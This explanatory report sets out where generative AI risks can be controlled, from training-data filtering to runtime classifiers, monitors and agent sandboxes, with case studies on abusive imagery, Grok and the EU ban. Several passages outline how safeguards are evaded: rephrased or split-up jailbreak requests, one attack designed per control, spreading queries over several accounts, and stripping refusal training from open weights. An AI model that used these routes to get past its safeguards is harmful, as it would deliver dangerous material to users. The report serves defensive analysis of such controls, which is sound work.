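# Which generative AI risks can be controlled at runtime and which need training-time or data-level measures

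## Where a generative model can be controlled, from training data to output

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a very large number of examples and uses them to produce text, images, audio or video. A model that drafts letters and illustrates birthday cards may also produce a sexual image of a real person, explain a step in making a nerve agent, reprint pages of a novel, or draw nearly every judge as a man. Developers can act against these outcomes at three stages. A data-level measure changes the material the model learns from, such as by filtering or licensing documents. A training-time measure changes how the model learns. A runtime control acts while people are using the finished model. The most common runtime control is a classifier, a second model that scores an input, an output or a whole exchange as permitted or not, combined with a rule that blocks whatever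 scores badly.

### From raw data to a finished model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides a model's life into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring and updates after release. The stages can overlap, and different companies sometimes handle different stages.

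In the first stage, developers gather text and images from across the internet, delete duplicates, adjust the mix of topics and sources, and filter out material they do not want the model to learn from. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the industry body Frontier Model Forum's account of current practice among its member AI developers, describes keyword lists that exclude documents with worrying terms and classifiers that detect subtler patterns. These can be the same classifiers that later guard the running product. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, reports that OpenAI reused its filter classifiers in this way when it removed sexual and violent content from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 3. A classifier can therefore be a data-level or a runtime control, depending on where the developer uses it.

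Filtering training data has two weaknesses that a better classifier would not fix. First, much knowledge is dual-use. The biology that helps a model assist with vaccine work overlaps with the biology of making a pathogen more dangerous, and deleting all of it would ruin the model for medicine. Second, a model may piece together a dangerous ability from documents that are individually harmless. Even so, opinion of the method has risen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a new finding that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards into a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers remove a broad domain of knowledge than when they target a narrow behaviour.

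In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who discovers a problem in the data after pretraining can therefore rarely afford to start again, and will look for a remedy at a later stage.

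Pretraining produces a base model, which has wide abilities but no built-in habit of declining requests. Developers add that habit in post-training, where they train the model to imitate examples of good answers and of refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In adversarial training, staff write attacks that get bad answers out of the model and then train it to resist them. Unlearning is more ambitious, because it uses further training to try to suppress a particular body of knowledge the model has already acquired.

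Frontier Model Forum distinguishes data filtering and unlearning, which are meant to leave a model without an ability, from refusal training, which leaves the ability in place and changes how the model responds to requests for it. Jailbreaks are possible because the ability is still there. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold, perhaps by rephrasing the request, breaking it into steps or using a language that was rare in training. If developers make a model too cautious while patching each new jailbreak, it starts to decline ordinary medical questions.

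### One request through a running system

People use generative models through systems built around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A user's request to such a system can pass through up to five points of control.

At runtime, a developer can first check the input. The simplest check matches the text against fixed patterns, which is fast and gives the same result every time but misses anything that depends on context. A developer can also instruct a general language model to judge whether the text is harmful. This takes little work to set up, but each judgement uses computing time and delays the answer. A dedicated classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, takes longer to build but is usually cheaper to run on heavy traffic. If the harm score crosses a threshold,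 the system blocks the request before it reaches the model.

The second point of control is generation. Refusal training from the earlier stage takes effect here, helped by a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before the user's words. The provider can also attach a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). Probes add almost no delay and may detect a problem even when both the question and the answer look harmless, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

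The provider then checks the output with the same range of tools, because a harmless-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer. Some dedicated classifiers score a response while the model is still producing it, so the provider can stop it partway. The provider can also alter the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better than automated tools, but they are slow, and many users would not want a stranger reading their conversations.

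Providers can also review an account's activity over time. Someone who wants forbidden instructions may ask for them as a series of small, innocuous questions, none of which any filter would block. Logs let the provider look for the pattern afterwards. According to Clifford, when the input filter keeps blocking a user's requests, the provider usually flags the user, then may issue a warning, reduce access or impose a ban. Users can evade this by spreading their questions over several accounts, so some providers verify identity before they grant access to sensitive abilities. Keeping logs also reduces users' privacy.

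The last point matters when the model can act as well as answer. An AI agent is a model that its developer has connected to tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. A gate on tool use can block some actions and allow others. The provider may run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no network access, or may require a person's approval before any code runs. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a November update on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), found that some developers ask users to confirm an agent's plan before it takes a step. The agent's task restricts how strict such limits can be, since an agent that has to send email must have some way to send it.

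Providers combine these controls, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the controls fail on the same inputs. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past several controls by designing an attack for each.

### Two kinds of mistake

A classifier can go wrong by letting harmful material through or by blocking harmless material. Two rates describe this. Recall is the share of harmful items that the control catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests in an hour, of which 100 are harmful (the figures are invented):

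| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even at these rates, more than half of the 189 blocked requests were harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. That share grows as harmful requests become rarer.

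Most classifiers give a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to block. Lowering the threshold might raise recall to 97% and the false positive rate to 5%. In this example, the service would then catch seven more harmful requests and block 396 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. It might clearly be worthwhile if each of the seven requests could help someone build a weapon, but not if they asked for rude poems. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and both rates are specific to the set of items used to measure them.

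### Hosted models and open weights

Runtime controls work only if someone runs them, and for a hosted model that is the provider. The weights stay on the provider's computers, users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and every request and response goes through the provider's checks. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own data. The provider can still inspect that data and refuse it.

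An open-weight model, such as Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This has considerable benefits: researchers can study the model directly, a hospital can run it on its own machines and keep patient records there, and speakers of a less common language can adapt it to their language without paying for pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

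The provider's runtime controls don't cover downloaded copies of a model, because the input classifier, output classifier and account records are separate programs and databases on the provider's servers, not part of the weights file. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the copy decides whether to use it, and Clifford notes that disabling one often takes changing a few lines of code. A company that builds a product on open weights can install its own checks, and responsible ones do, but those checks apply only to that company's customers.

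The developer also cannot take the release back. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private machines. A hosted provider that learns of a new jailbreak can update its service for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but a plan that relies on runtime controls also depends on keeping the weights secret.

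The only safeguards that travel with a model's weights are those the developer built in through data and training. Removing refusal training is much easier than teaching a model knowledge it lacks, according to evidence covered in the discussion of weapons information. Developers of open models publish little about their data or training measures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open models released in 2025. Six described some data curation, a few of them in three sentences or fewer, and some of these descriptions concerned later safety training rather than pretraining data. None mentioned training methods designed for tamper resistance, which is the amount of further training a safeguard withstands before the suppressed ability returns.

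### The risks, as the US standards agency lists them

To match controls to risks one needs a list of risks. A convenient one comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the companion volume called the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1, July 2024), sets out twelve categories for organisations to use voluntarily:

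- CBRN information or capabilities, where the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which covers over-reliance on a system and emotional attachment to it
- information integrity, chiefly misinformation and disinformation
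- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading and/or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, or trouble inherited from other companies' data and models

Four of these risks recur below, and their definitions are broader or narrower than their labels suggest. NIST defines the CBRN information risk as easier access to dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or agents, as well as help with putting that knowledge together or with design. Much of the knowledge is already public, so the concern is what a model adds for someone without scientific training. In 2024 NIST judged, from the studies then available, that language models offered little beyond a search engine. That judgement is now dated, as Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models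 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons.

Harmful bias covers the amplification of historical and social prejudice, as when image generators asked for chief executives or doctors show too few women. It also covers unequal performance, such as worse answers in some languages or dialects, and outputs that are too similar. Intellectual property covers the unauthorised replication of copyrighted, trademarked or licensed material and the exposure of trade secrets. Part of the cause is memorisation, in which a model stores training text or images in its weights so completely that it can reproduce them almost exactly. The obscene and abusive category covers imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of adults. Hateful text falls under another category.

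NIST suggests actions for all twelve categories and tags each action with the risks it addresses. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) counts 203 of these actions, the most in any of the 13 frameworks it compares. The tags don't show at which stage an organisation should deal with a risk, and the same risk often comes up at several stages. One action is to review training data for CBRN information and intellectual property, remove it where appropriate, and then catch outputs that reproduce particular training data. For abusive imagery, NIST separately suggests assessing the training data and using a content filter. To reduce bias, it suggests, in a single sentence, re-sampling, which changes the data, adversarial training, which changes the learning, and re-ranking, which chooses among outputs the model has already produced. NIST even tags content filters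 as an action against harmful bias, although a filter scores outputs one at a time and so can't detect a shortage of women across a thousand pictures of doctors.

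## How to tell whether a runtime control can address a risk

Some harms escape a content filter no matter how accurate it becomes, for a reason that predates generative AI. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, shows which rules one program can enforce by watching another run. That result and a later extension of it lead to four questions that a developer or an auditor can ask about any risk before anyone builds a classifier.

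### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's monitor follows a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and file permission checks in operating systems work this way. The monitor has a record of the steps so far and the one about to happen, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different input.

One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file, which could stop a downloaded program from leaking private data. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read a file yet. It allows every step until the program reads a file, and after that it halts the program at the first attempt to send a message.

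A monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Let σ be a run (one sequence of steps), and let P̂(σ) mean that σ is acceptable.

- The rule judges each run by itself. If Π is the set of all runs the program can produce, the program obeys the rule exactly when P̂(σ) is true for every σ in Π.
- A bad beginning never turns good. If a sequence of steps is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
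- Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt it.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech: it covers rules against some bad event that happens at a definite moment and that nothing later can undo. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, write the definition as follows, where t ∉ S means that run t breaks rule S, and m ≤ t means that t begins with the steps m:

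A property of a system's runs is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning such that any run with the same beginning also violates it.

In the file example, m is everything up to and including the forbidden message.

Many reasonable requirements do not fit this definition. Suppose a shop must eventually deliver whatever a customer has paid for. The parcel may still come however long the customer has waited, so no finite wait breaks the rule. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else after it takes the money, but it cannot make the shop deliver. Similarly, an output filter can block a chatbot's bad medical advice but cannot supply good advice. Ray notes in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) that monitors able to hold back or insert steps can enforce somewhat more than safety properties. However, an agent's payment or email usually cannot be recalled once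 sent.

A runtime monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor could prevent it only by stopping time.

### Rules about many runs

Clarkson and Schneider call rules about whole sets of runs hyperproperties. They give the example of a service contract. A monitor can check the rule "The average response time in each run is under one second" one run at a time. It can't check "The average response time over all runs is under one second" that way, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

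A property P is a set of acceptable runs, and a program satisfies it when the set T of the program's possible runs is contained in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and the program satisfies it when T is one of those sets (T ∈ H). We can check T ⊆ P one run at a time, but checking T ∈ H may require all of T at once.

A requirement that a model draw women as often as men when users ask for a judge is of this second type. One picture of a male judge does not violate it, and even ten in a row would not prove a violation, since the next ten could be women.

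Other kinds of unfairness can be seen by comparing as few as two runs. Suppose a model scores job applications, and two applications that differ only in the first name receive different scores. Either score might look reasonable on its own. The requirement that such applications be treated alike is known as individual fairness. *CertiFair* (2022), which presents a method for checking neural networks, treats it as a hyperproperty because finding a violation requires searching through pairs of inputs. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness, which concerns probabilities over a population. A program that accepts 40% of minority applicants and 70% of majority applicants might violate group fairness even if no single decision looks wrong.

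Hyperproperties also differ from safety properties in that a filter can make a program break them by removing some of its outputs. Removing runs can never make a program break a safety property, because the remaining runs were already acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options makes the program always reveal the secret. Similarly, a nudity filter that wrongly blocked more pictures of women than of men would make an image service's output less balanced.

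The designer of a control partly decides what counts as one run. A filter that scores a single answer treats that answer as the run. A provider that keeps logs can instead treat a month of one account's activity as the run. A rule against collecting every step of a dangerous recipe is then broken at a definite moment, when the account receives the last missing step. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues tested this idea on an AI agent that shared calendar details. A guard that kept a running total stopped the agent from disclosing more than its user had agreed to, while one that only compared each action with the task made little difference.

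But a longer log does not always help. Pandey and colleagues also describe a scheduling assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers one free slot when the user has an ordinary meeting and a different one when the user has a confidential interview. Each offer is harmless on its own, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy. To detect this, an auditor has to run the assistant twice, changing only the reason for the appointment, and compare the results.

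Some monitors compare runs. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) gives methods for enforcing certain hyperproperties, which are rules that relate multiple runs. When runs arrive one after another, as requests to a chatbot do, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. So a rule about many outputs puts a risk beyond an ordinary filter, but not always beyond every runtime control. Fairness monitors, which check for harmful bias, are one runtime control that can apply such a rule.

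### Four questions to ask about a risk

1. Does the harm occur when the model produces an output, or has it already occurred in collecting data and training?
2. Can a reviewer see the harm in one output and its context?
3. Does judging the output need facts that the monitor lacks, such as consent, ownership or the user's purpose?
4. Does the party that runs the control hold the weights, so that nobody can use the model without it?

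The question about timing comes first because a monitor acts only during a run and cannot prevent harm that occurred before it. NIST cites a report that several widely used training datasets contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. A developer who downloaded one of those datasets had the images before the model generated anything. Even a perfect output filter would not have removed them, so only a data-level measure can address this harm.

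One way to tell whether a risk can be detected in a single output is to imagine giving a careful reviewer one output, the conversation around it, and all the relevant facts. If the reviewer could say that the output breaks the rule, a filter on single outputs is at least possible. If the reviewer would need to compare many outputs, someone has to make that comparison, either in tests or with a monitor that keeps records. In that case, the remedy will often be a change to the data or the training.

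The thought experiment assumes that the reviewer has all the facts, but a real monitor often does not. Schneider described an early form of this problem, in which a rule against sending messages works only if its author has listed every way a program can send one. With generative models, the deciding fact may lie outside the system. A realistic intimate image of an adult looks the same whether or not that person agreed to it. A page of prose does not show whether the service has a licence for it. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack.

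Ray contrasts two rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. Software can check a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by adding up the amounts. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to check, because a classifier has to judge what counts as personal information and can get it wrong. *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; updated 2025), points out that standards for acceptable output also vary with the cultural or scientific setting. For example, a picture that is acceptable in a medical school may need to be blocked in a children's game.

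A provider that lacks a fact can try to obtain it, for instance by verifying that a user works at a laboratory or by asking for proof of consent. It can also adopt a broader rule that doesn't require the fact, such as refusing sexual images of any identifiable person. Schneider's analysis supports this, since a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one. However, the stricter rule blocks some acceptable requests, and in the extreme case it blocks everything. Few people would lose much from a ban on sexual images of identifiable people, but a ban on virology would greatly hinder medicine.

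The question about the weights comes from Schneider's assumptions about the monitor. The monitor must receive every relevant step and be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. A provider can meet these conditions for a hosted model but not for copies that other people have downloaded, so whether a runtime control can work depends on how the developer releases the model as well as on the risk.

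Favourable answers to all four questions show only that a runtime control is possible. Whether a particular classifier is good enough still depends on its recall and false positive rate.

### Koch's rubric for agents

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a more detailed checklist for AI agents. Standards such as NIST's set goals, but a runtime control needs a rule that software can apply, so Koch first rewrites each requirement as a list of seven items, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. For example, a company may require that its purchasing agent send orders only to approved vendors. The agent (a) tries to create an order (x) against a vendor's record (r). The system checks that the vendor is on the approved list (φ), allows or denies the order (δ), and stores a signed record of the decision (ε). The procurement department is responsible for the rule (o). A requirement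 that doesn't fit this form is probably not ready for software to enforce.

Koch then uses six criteria to assess how well the requirement suits runtime enforcement. The criteria are easiest to follow when the requirement is compared with a second one, that the agent's ranking of suppliers should remain fair, explainable and contestable.

The first criterion is the timing of the harm. A runtime control is most useful when someone has to prevent the harm before the action, as with an order to a fraudulent vendor. Reviewers mostly discover unfair rankings later. The second criterion is observability before the action, meaning whether the system already has the information it needs. The database contains both the vendor's number and the approved list, but evidence of unfairness may appear only after months of rankings.

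Two further criteria concern the rule itself. Determinacy is high when the rule is clear-cut, as "on the list" is, and low when people can disagree about what it means, as they can with "fair". Judgement load is the amount of social or ethical judgement each decision requires. Checking a list requires almost none, but deciding whether a ranking treats a new supplier fairly requires a good deal.

The remaining criteria are reversibility and clarity of evidence. The case for intervening at once is stronger when a mistake is hard to undo. A company may not recover money it has paid a vendor, but it can correct a ranking before placing an order. A log can show exactly which order the system blocked and why, but no comparable entry would establish that a ranking was fair.

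Koch rates the approved-vendor rule and human approval for purchases above €5,000 "high" for runtime enforceability. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs rates "high to medium", making all its actions traceable and replayable rates "medium to high", and fair ranking rates "low". The company should address ranking through the agent's design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Design still matters for the requirements with higher ratings. For example, the approved-vendor rule is much easier to enforce if the agent has access only to purchasing tools.

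Nobody has yet tested this design method. Koch calls the work a "position-plus-method paper" and leaves trials in real deployments to future research. The paper offers no rule for combining the six criteria into one rating, and no evidence that two reviewers would rate the same requirement alike.

The rubric is still a useful supplement to the four questions, because a rule can concern a single output and need no outside facts, yet be too vague for software to apply. The questions also fill gaps in the rubric. Koch assumes that an organisation controls its own agent, so the rubric doesn't cover users who hold the weights or harm during training. Koch gives fair ranking a low rating because "fair" is vague, but an ordinary filter couldn't enforce even a precise definition. If the company required small suppliers to reach the top three as often as large ones with similar bids, no single ranking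 could break the rule.

### Provisional answers for four risks

The answers below are starting points. The evidence on how well each measure works may change them.

| Risk | Does the harm begin at output? | Can one output show it? | Facts a monitor may lack | First choice for a hosted model | First choice for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene and abusive images | Partly; the training data may already contain abuse images | Usually | Whether an adult in the image consented | Filter outputs and clean the data | Clean the data |
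| CBRN information | Mostly | Often, but not if the user splits up the request | The user's purpose | Monitor exchanges and accounts | Remove the knowledge before release |
| Copyright infringement | Partly; developers copy works in order to train on them | Yes for near-exact copying, if the original is available for comparison | Ownership, licences and legal exceptions | Block copied output; license or filter the data | License, filter or deduplicate the data |
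| Harmful bias | Mostly | Not if it is an imbalance between groups | The right baseline for comparison | Measure across outputs; change the data or training | Change the data or training before release |

A single row often covers several different harms, and official guides have the same problem. Alt and colleagues match 28 risks with 20 countermeasures, and their single entry for "problematic and biased outputs" lists twelve of them, including output filtering. They acknowledge that the matches are not always clear-cut. To tell whether a filter would help, a reader has to split such an entry into separate harms and answer the four questions for each.

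The risk from obscene and abusive images has at least three parts. Existing abuse images in a dataset do harm before any output, so the developer has to remove them. A newly generated sexual image of a child does its harm at output, and no consent or licence could make it acceptable, so a hosted service can block it without knowing anything about the user. Whether an intimate image of an adult is acceptable may depend on consent, so the service needs either outside information or a blanket ban. A service still needs the filter after the developer cleans the data because, as NIST warns, capable models trained on clean data can still produce synthetic abuse images. Neither measure removes that risk for an open-weight model.

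Copyright risks can also arise at different stages. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the EU's Court of Justice on a case that Like Company brought against Google in Hungary, treats training, the trained model and the chatbot's answer as separate legal matters. Szpunar finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles, but presumes that the Gemini chatbot used them in its answers. It could do so through retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents when a request arrives and passes them to the model. Cleaning the training data would not change an answer produced this way, but a runtime rule about which documents the system may retrieve or quote could prevent it.

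It is less certain whether model weights that can generate a protected work are themselves a copy of it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to say yes only where the work is easy to extract. If courts take that view, publishing the weights might amount to distributing such a work, and an output filter on the developer's own service would not prevent it.

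Which control can address the risk of a model giving out weapons information depends on how the user asks. An output classifier may catch complete instructions in a single answer, but if the user splits the request into many small questions, the provider needs to review the account. A legitimate researcher may send the same questions, in which case the provider needs to know who is asking.

A monitor can detect some harmful bias in a single output. NIST notes that image generators sometimes produce stereotyped pictures even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. If a user asks for a female judge and gets a picture of a man, software can detect the mismatch and generate another picture. If the prompt says only "a judge", software can't identify bias from a single picture, so the developer has to count men and women across many pictures and compare the result with a baseline. The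 baseline could be the proportion of women among current judges, the proportion in the adult population, or half. NIST acknowledges that the appropriate baseline can be hard to establish, and people who disagree about it will also disagree about whether the model is biased.

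## Obscene and abusive images: filtering outputs and cleaning training data

An image service has to deal with at least three kinds of sexual image. Legal adult content shows consenting adults or invented ones, and companies differ on whether to allow it. A non-consensual intimate image shows a real, identifiable adult without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows a child in a sexual way. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that laws around the world already criminalise realistic synthetic images that reproduce a real child's likeness, though the treatment of drawings and other fictional depictions varies.

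A control needs different information for each kind of image. To keep adult content off a service, it only has to detect nudity or sexual activity. To detect child abuse material, it also has to determine whether the person looks under 18. For an intimate image of an adult, the deciding fact is whether the person consented.

### Checking words, pictures and fingerprints

A hosted image service can check the user's request, any photograph the user uploads, and the picture the model produces. A prompt classifier scores the words of the request, so the service can refuse before using computing time to generate an image. But an innocent request sometimes produces a nude picture, and when a user asks to change a photograph, most of the relevant information is in the photograph.

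Image classifiers cover that gap. Developers train them on pictures that people have labelled, and the finished classifier gives a new picture a score for nudity, sexual activity or some other category. The same classifier can score uploads and outputs. Nudity is the easier judgement. Age is much harder, as Creţu and colleagues found when they tested more than 20 automated ways of detecting children. On one set of about 10,000 captioned web images, the best method of each type performed as follows:

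| What the method used | Images of children it found | Other images it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The last method found the most children partly because it flagged so many images, nearly two thirds of which contained no child. These images are photographs and drawings from the web, so the rates may differ for images a model generates, but they give an idea of how often an age check can fail.

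How much this matters depends on the service's rules. A service that blocks all nudity does not need to estimate anyone's age to block a picture, though it may need to when deciding what to report to the police. A service that permits adult content relies on the age estimate, the weakest component of its control on abuse material, for every nude picture it lets through.

The third tool is hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different cryptographic hash, so this type finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it can also match resized or compressed copies. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft created, is a perceptual hash. Child-protection organisations compile hashes of confirmed abuse images, and a company can compare its files with the list without keeping the images.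 A match is strong evidence that a file shows abuse, because somebody has already examined the original.

Hash matching works well when people share known abuse images, and it can stop someone from uploading one for editing. It does very little about newly generated images because they aren't copies of anything on the hash list, so only a classifier can stop them at the moment of generation. If a hotline later confirms a generated image and adds its hash to the list, other sites can block further copies, but by then somebody has already shared it.

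### Why a nudity detector cannot settle consent

An intimate image can look the same whether or not the person shown agreed to it. A classifier must give identical images the same score, so improving it would not help it tell the two cases apart.

A nudity detector also misses some harmful images. For example, a photograph edited to show a colleague in a bikini and a sexual pose may contain no nudity.

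A rule about editing can deal with both problems, because it applies to the change a user asks for as well as to the final picture. The service refuses a request if the upload is a photograph of a real person and the edit would undress or sexualise that person. It already has the information it needs for both checks and doesn't have to find out who consented. The rule blocks some legitimate requests, such as those from adults editing pictures of themselves, and it can fail when the software mistakes a photograph for a drawing. It is an example of the stricter rule that Schneider's analysis allows.

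The alternative is to find out whether the person depicted has consented. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, wants services to request consent whenever they depict a real person. A tick-box would record only what the user claims, so a reliable system would have to contact the person in the picture and confirm their identity. That would mean collecting more personal data about someone who may never have used the service. Tech Policy Press quotes one critic, Semenzin, who argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they didn't consent once the image is circulating.

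### The Grok affair

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok alter it with a short text request. Users had Grok remove the clothes from photographs of women and children, and the resulting images, many of them photorealistic, spread on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and is best read as an estimate.

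On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation and editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures, but subscribers could still make the same ones as before. On 14 January, X announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. This second limit covers pictures that a nudity detector would allow. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, called X's measures a "welcome development" the next day but kept its investigation open, as the law firm CMS recounts in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

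X introduced the rule within weeks of the first reports, which suggests that it could have done so before launching the feature. The model was hosted, and the harm came from its outputs. Vergnolle blames priorities and cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users.

It is less clear how well the limits have worked since. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered a June investigation that found explicit AI-generated pictures still on the Grok platform. But hosting old pictures is a different failure from generating new ones. A rule on editing doesn't remove existing images, so a company has to find and delete them separately, a task that suits hash matching.

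Ofcom opened its formal case on 12 January 2026. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, so the case concerns X as a place where people share pictures. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services that offer search, produce pornography or let users interact, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

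On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could see some age-restricted pornography. X fixed this, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The case is still open (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and Ofcom has not issued provisional findings. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

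The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. That case was also undecided in early December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If a provider leaves a harmful feature out of its risk assessment, it can run good classifiers on everything the assessment covers and still miss that feature.

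### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent. It also prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The person must also have agreed to that particular generation or manipulation, so consent to the original photograph is not enough. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

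The ban covers only some image generators. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, the international network of hotlines that take reports of abuse images, a provider breaks the rule on child abuse material by offering a system intended to make it. A provider also breaks the rule if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material, a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The ban sets no minimum recall for "adequate" safeguards, so regulators and courts will have to decide how good a classifier must be.

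The ban's wording is also narrower than X's January rule in one respect. It refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, and a picture of someone in a bikini may show neither. A provider could therefore comply with the ban using a control too weak to prevent the harm seen on X.

Runtime controls need a willing operator, and some operators have no interest in filtering outputs or cleaning training data. "Nudification" websites exist to make the pictures that a runtime control would block. Nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though a day is too short to judge enforcement.

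### Abuse images in training data

Abuse images that a developer has already collected need a data-level measure because they are a problem regardless of what the model generates. Possessing them is unlawful, and survivors suffer again when someone copies and uses a record of their abuse.

Abusive images can enter a dataset without anyone choosing them, as happened with LAION-5B. The non-profit LAION compiled this dataset from the web as a list of more than five billion links to images, each with a caption, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image models. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He used perceptual and cryptographic hashes to find copies of known images, a nearest-neighbour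 search to find pictures that resembled those, and classifiers to help identify others that might not be on any list of known images.

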